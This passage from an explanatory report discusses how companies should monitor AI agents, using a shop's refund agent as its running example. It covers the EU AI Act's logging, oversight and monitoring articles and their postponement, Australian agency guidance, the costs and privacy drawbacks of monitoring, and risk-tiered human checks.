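Whether retrofitting costs more, as Srikumar and Nguyen claim, hardly changes the result. The loss before anyone notices the fault and the chance that the early monitors are the right ones matter far more. A company whose agent handles ten requests a day would lose about $224 in two weeks from the same fault, so it should skip the $30,000 system and have an employee check every refund.

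### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants could well be.

Four articles of the EU AI Act set the main duties: *Article 12* on logging, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on deployers (the organisations that use a system) and *Article 72* on monitoring by providers (the companies that supply the system).

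| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Which fields to log, except in remote biometric identification |
| 14 | Provider | People can monitor the system, notice anomalies, override it and stop it safely | How fast an alert must arrive, and how many people must be available |
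| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep logs for at least six months | How often to check, and what share of runs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan, including interactions with other AI systems where relevant | What the plan must contain |

The Act favours building oversight in early. Under Article 14, the provider must either build oversight measures into the system before selling it or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that where appropriate the system should have built-in constraints it can't override.

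The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 14 and 26, partly because the technical standards were late. The articles now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They apply to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The postponement doesn't mention Article 72. But under that article, providers check their systems against requirements that don't yet apply, so it is hard to see what they could have to do until those requirements apply. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027. The earlier wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu shows beside the new one, called for detailed legal provisions and a list of what each plan must include.

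Systems already in use before these dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A company that launched its applicant-screening agent in November 2027 could avoid the logging duty for some time. It isn't clear whether a year of weekly prompt edits would add up to a significant change.

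The gaps in the table can leave a company unsure what to log. Article 12 requires remote biometric identification systems to log the database they searched, which is much like recording the refund policy's version. It has no such requirement for other systems. A regulator might argue that a screening agent's log is inadequate without the version of the hiring criteria, but the company couldn't learn this from the article.

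The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic took six to eight months to find the earliest of its incidents, and a company that had deleted its transcripts after six months might have had nothing left to search. European trading rules are far more specific and require alerts within five seconds. Perhaps no single number could suit every AI system, but without one, each company sets its own.

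### Official guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies go further than the Act by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent.

Read strictly, this advice would rule out the refund agent because it handles addresses and sends money. The shop could follow the advice partway by having an ordinary program apply the 14-day limit and pay the refund, while the agent reads customers' messages and drafts replies. The program could still contain the outdated policy, but the shop would have one line of code to check instead of thousands of decisions.

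In a separate July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate asks for monitoring throughout a task. It suggests live monitoring, alerts about anomalies, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt the agent.

This kind of advice covers the right components, but a company also needs to know how much of each is enough. Rao and colleagues' list of unsettled questions in the field includes how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. Practitioners at the NIST workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods.

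### The case against heavy early monitoring

Monitoring everything from the first day is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen conclude that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. For the refund agent, storage is cheap and staff time is the main expense. Reviewing 200 runs a day at ten minutes each takes 33 hours, a day's work for about four full-time employees. Srikumar and Nguyen also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, where people review similar streams of alerts, experience burnout.

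Privacy is another objection. Besides the agent's actions, the gateway's log records which employee approved each refund, how long they took and how often a colleague overruled them. A manager could easily use this to rank staff, and employees who expected that might start approving cases quickly instead of carefully. Customers who write to the shop about a broken lamp may also not expect three people and a second AI model to read their message.

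Article 26 of the EU AI Act partly addresses the privacy risks of monitoring. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and data-protection law can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that privacy protections should be part of the log format from the start, including who can read an entry and how long it is kept. This is a reason to design monitoring early and to have it collect less, because deleting a field later doesn't help a customer whose data has already leaked.

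The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows before launch how the agent will fail. The six failures on the shop's list are guesses. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes eight weeks of incidents in which thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure. A team that has built 40 alarms around its guesses may spend its days responding to them, and feel safe when none go off.

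The shop can address much of this by treating records and alarms separately. It can save compact details of every run, which will help with failures it hasn't anticipated, and start with a few alarms for outcomes it is sure it doesn't want. It can add more alarms once real faults show where they are needed.

### Matching monitoring to risk

The usual response to the cost of monitoring is to monitor heavily only where the stakes are high. Srikumar and Nguyen complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and propose that they choose based on risk instead. An agent that summarises meetings needs much less monitoring than one that checks loan applications.

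IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, built monitoring into an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone once the user confirms | A sample every two weeks |
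| 30% | Correcting links between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix | An engineer approves each fix |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing | People do the work |

Sorting requests by type is better than giving the whole agent one rating, because a single agent can do both harmless and dangerous things. The scores still need care. For example, Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives someone access to the wrong files, withdrawing access later doesn't make them forget what they read.

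The two-week sample wouldn't suit the shop, because customers who get undeserved refunds won't object, and the shop would pay 5,600 such refunds in 14 days. At Dayos, by contrast, a user who asked for a password reset will object if it doesn't work. A risk score for the refund agent therefore has to include the number of cases a day and whether anyone affected has a reason to complain.

On that basis, the shop might let the agent look up orders freely, with staff reviewing a few lookups a month. It would check every payment automatically at the gateway and have people review a sample of the decisions that depend on photographs. If the first month's sample showed that the agent judged photographs well but often promised discounts, the shop could move its reviewers from the photographs to the messages.
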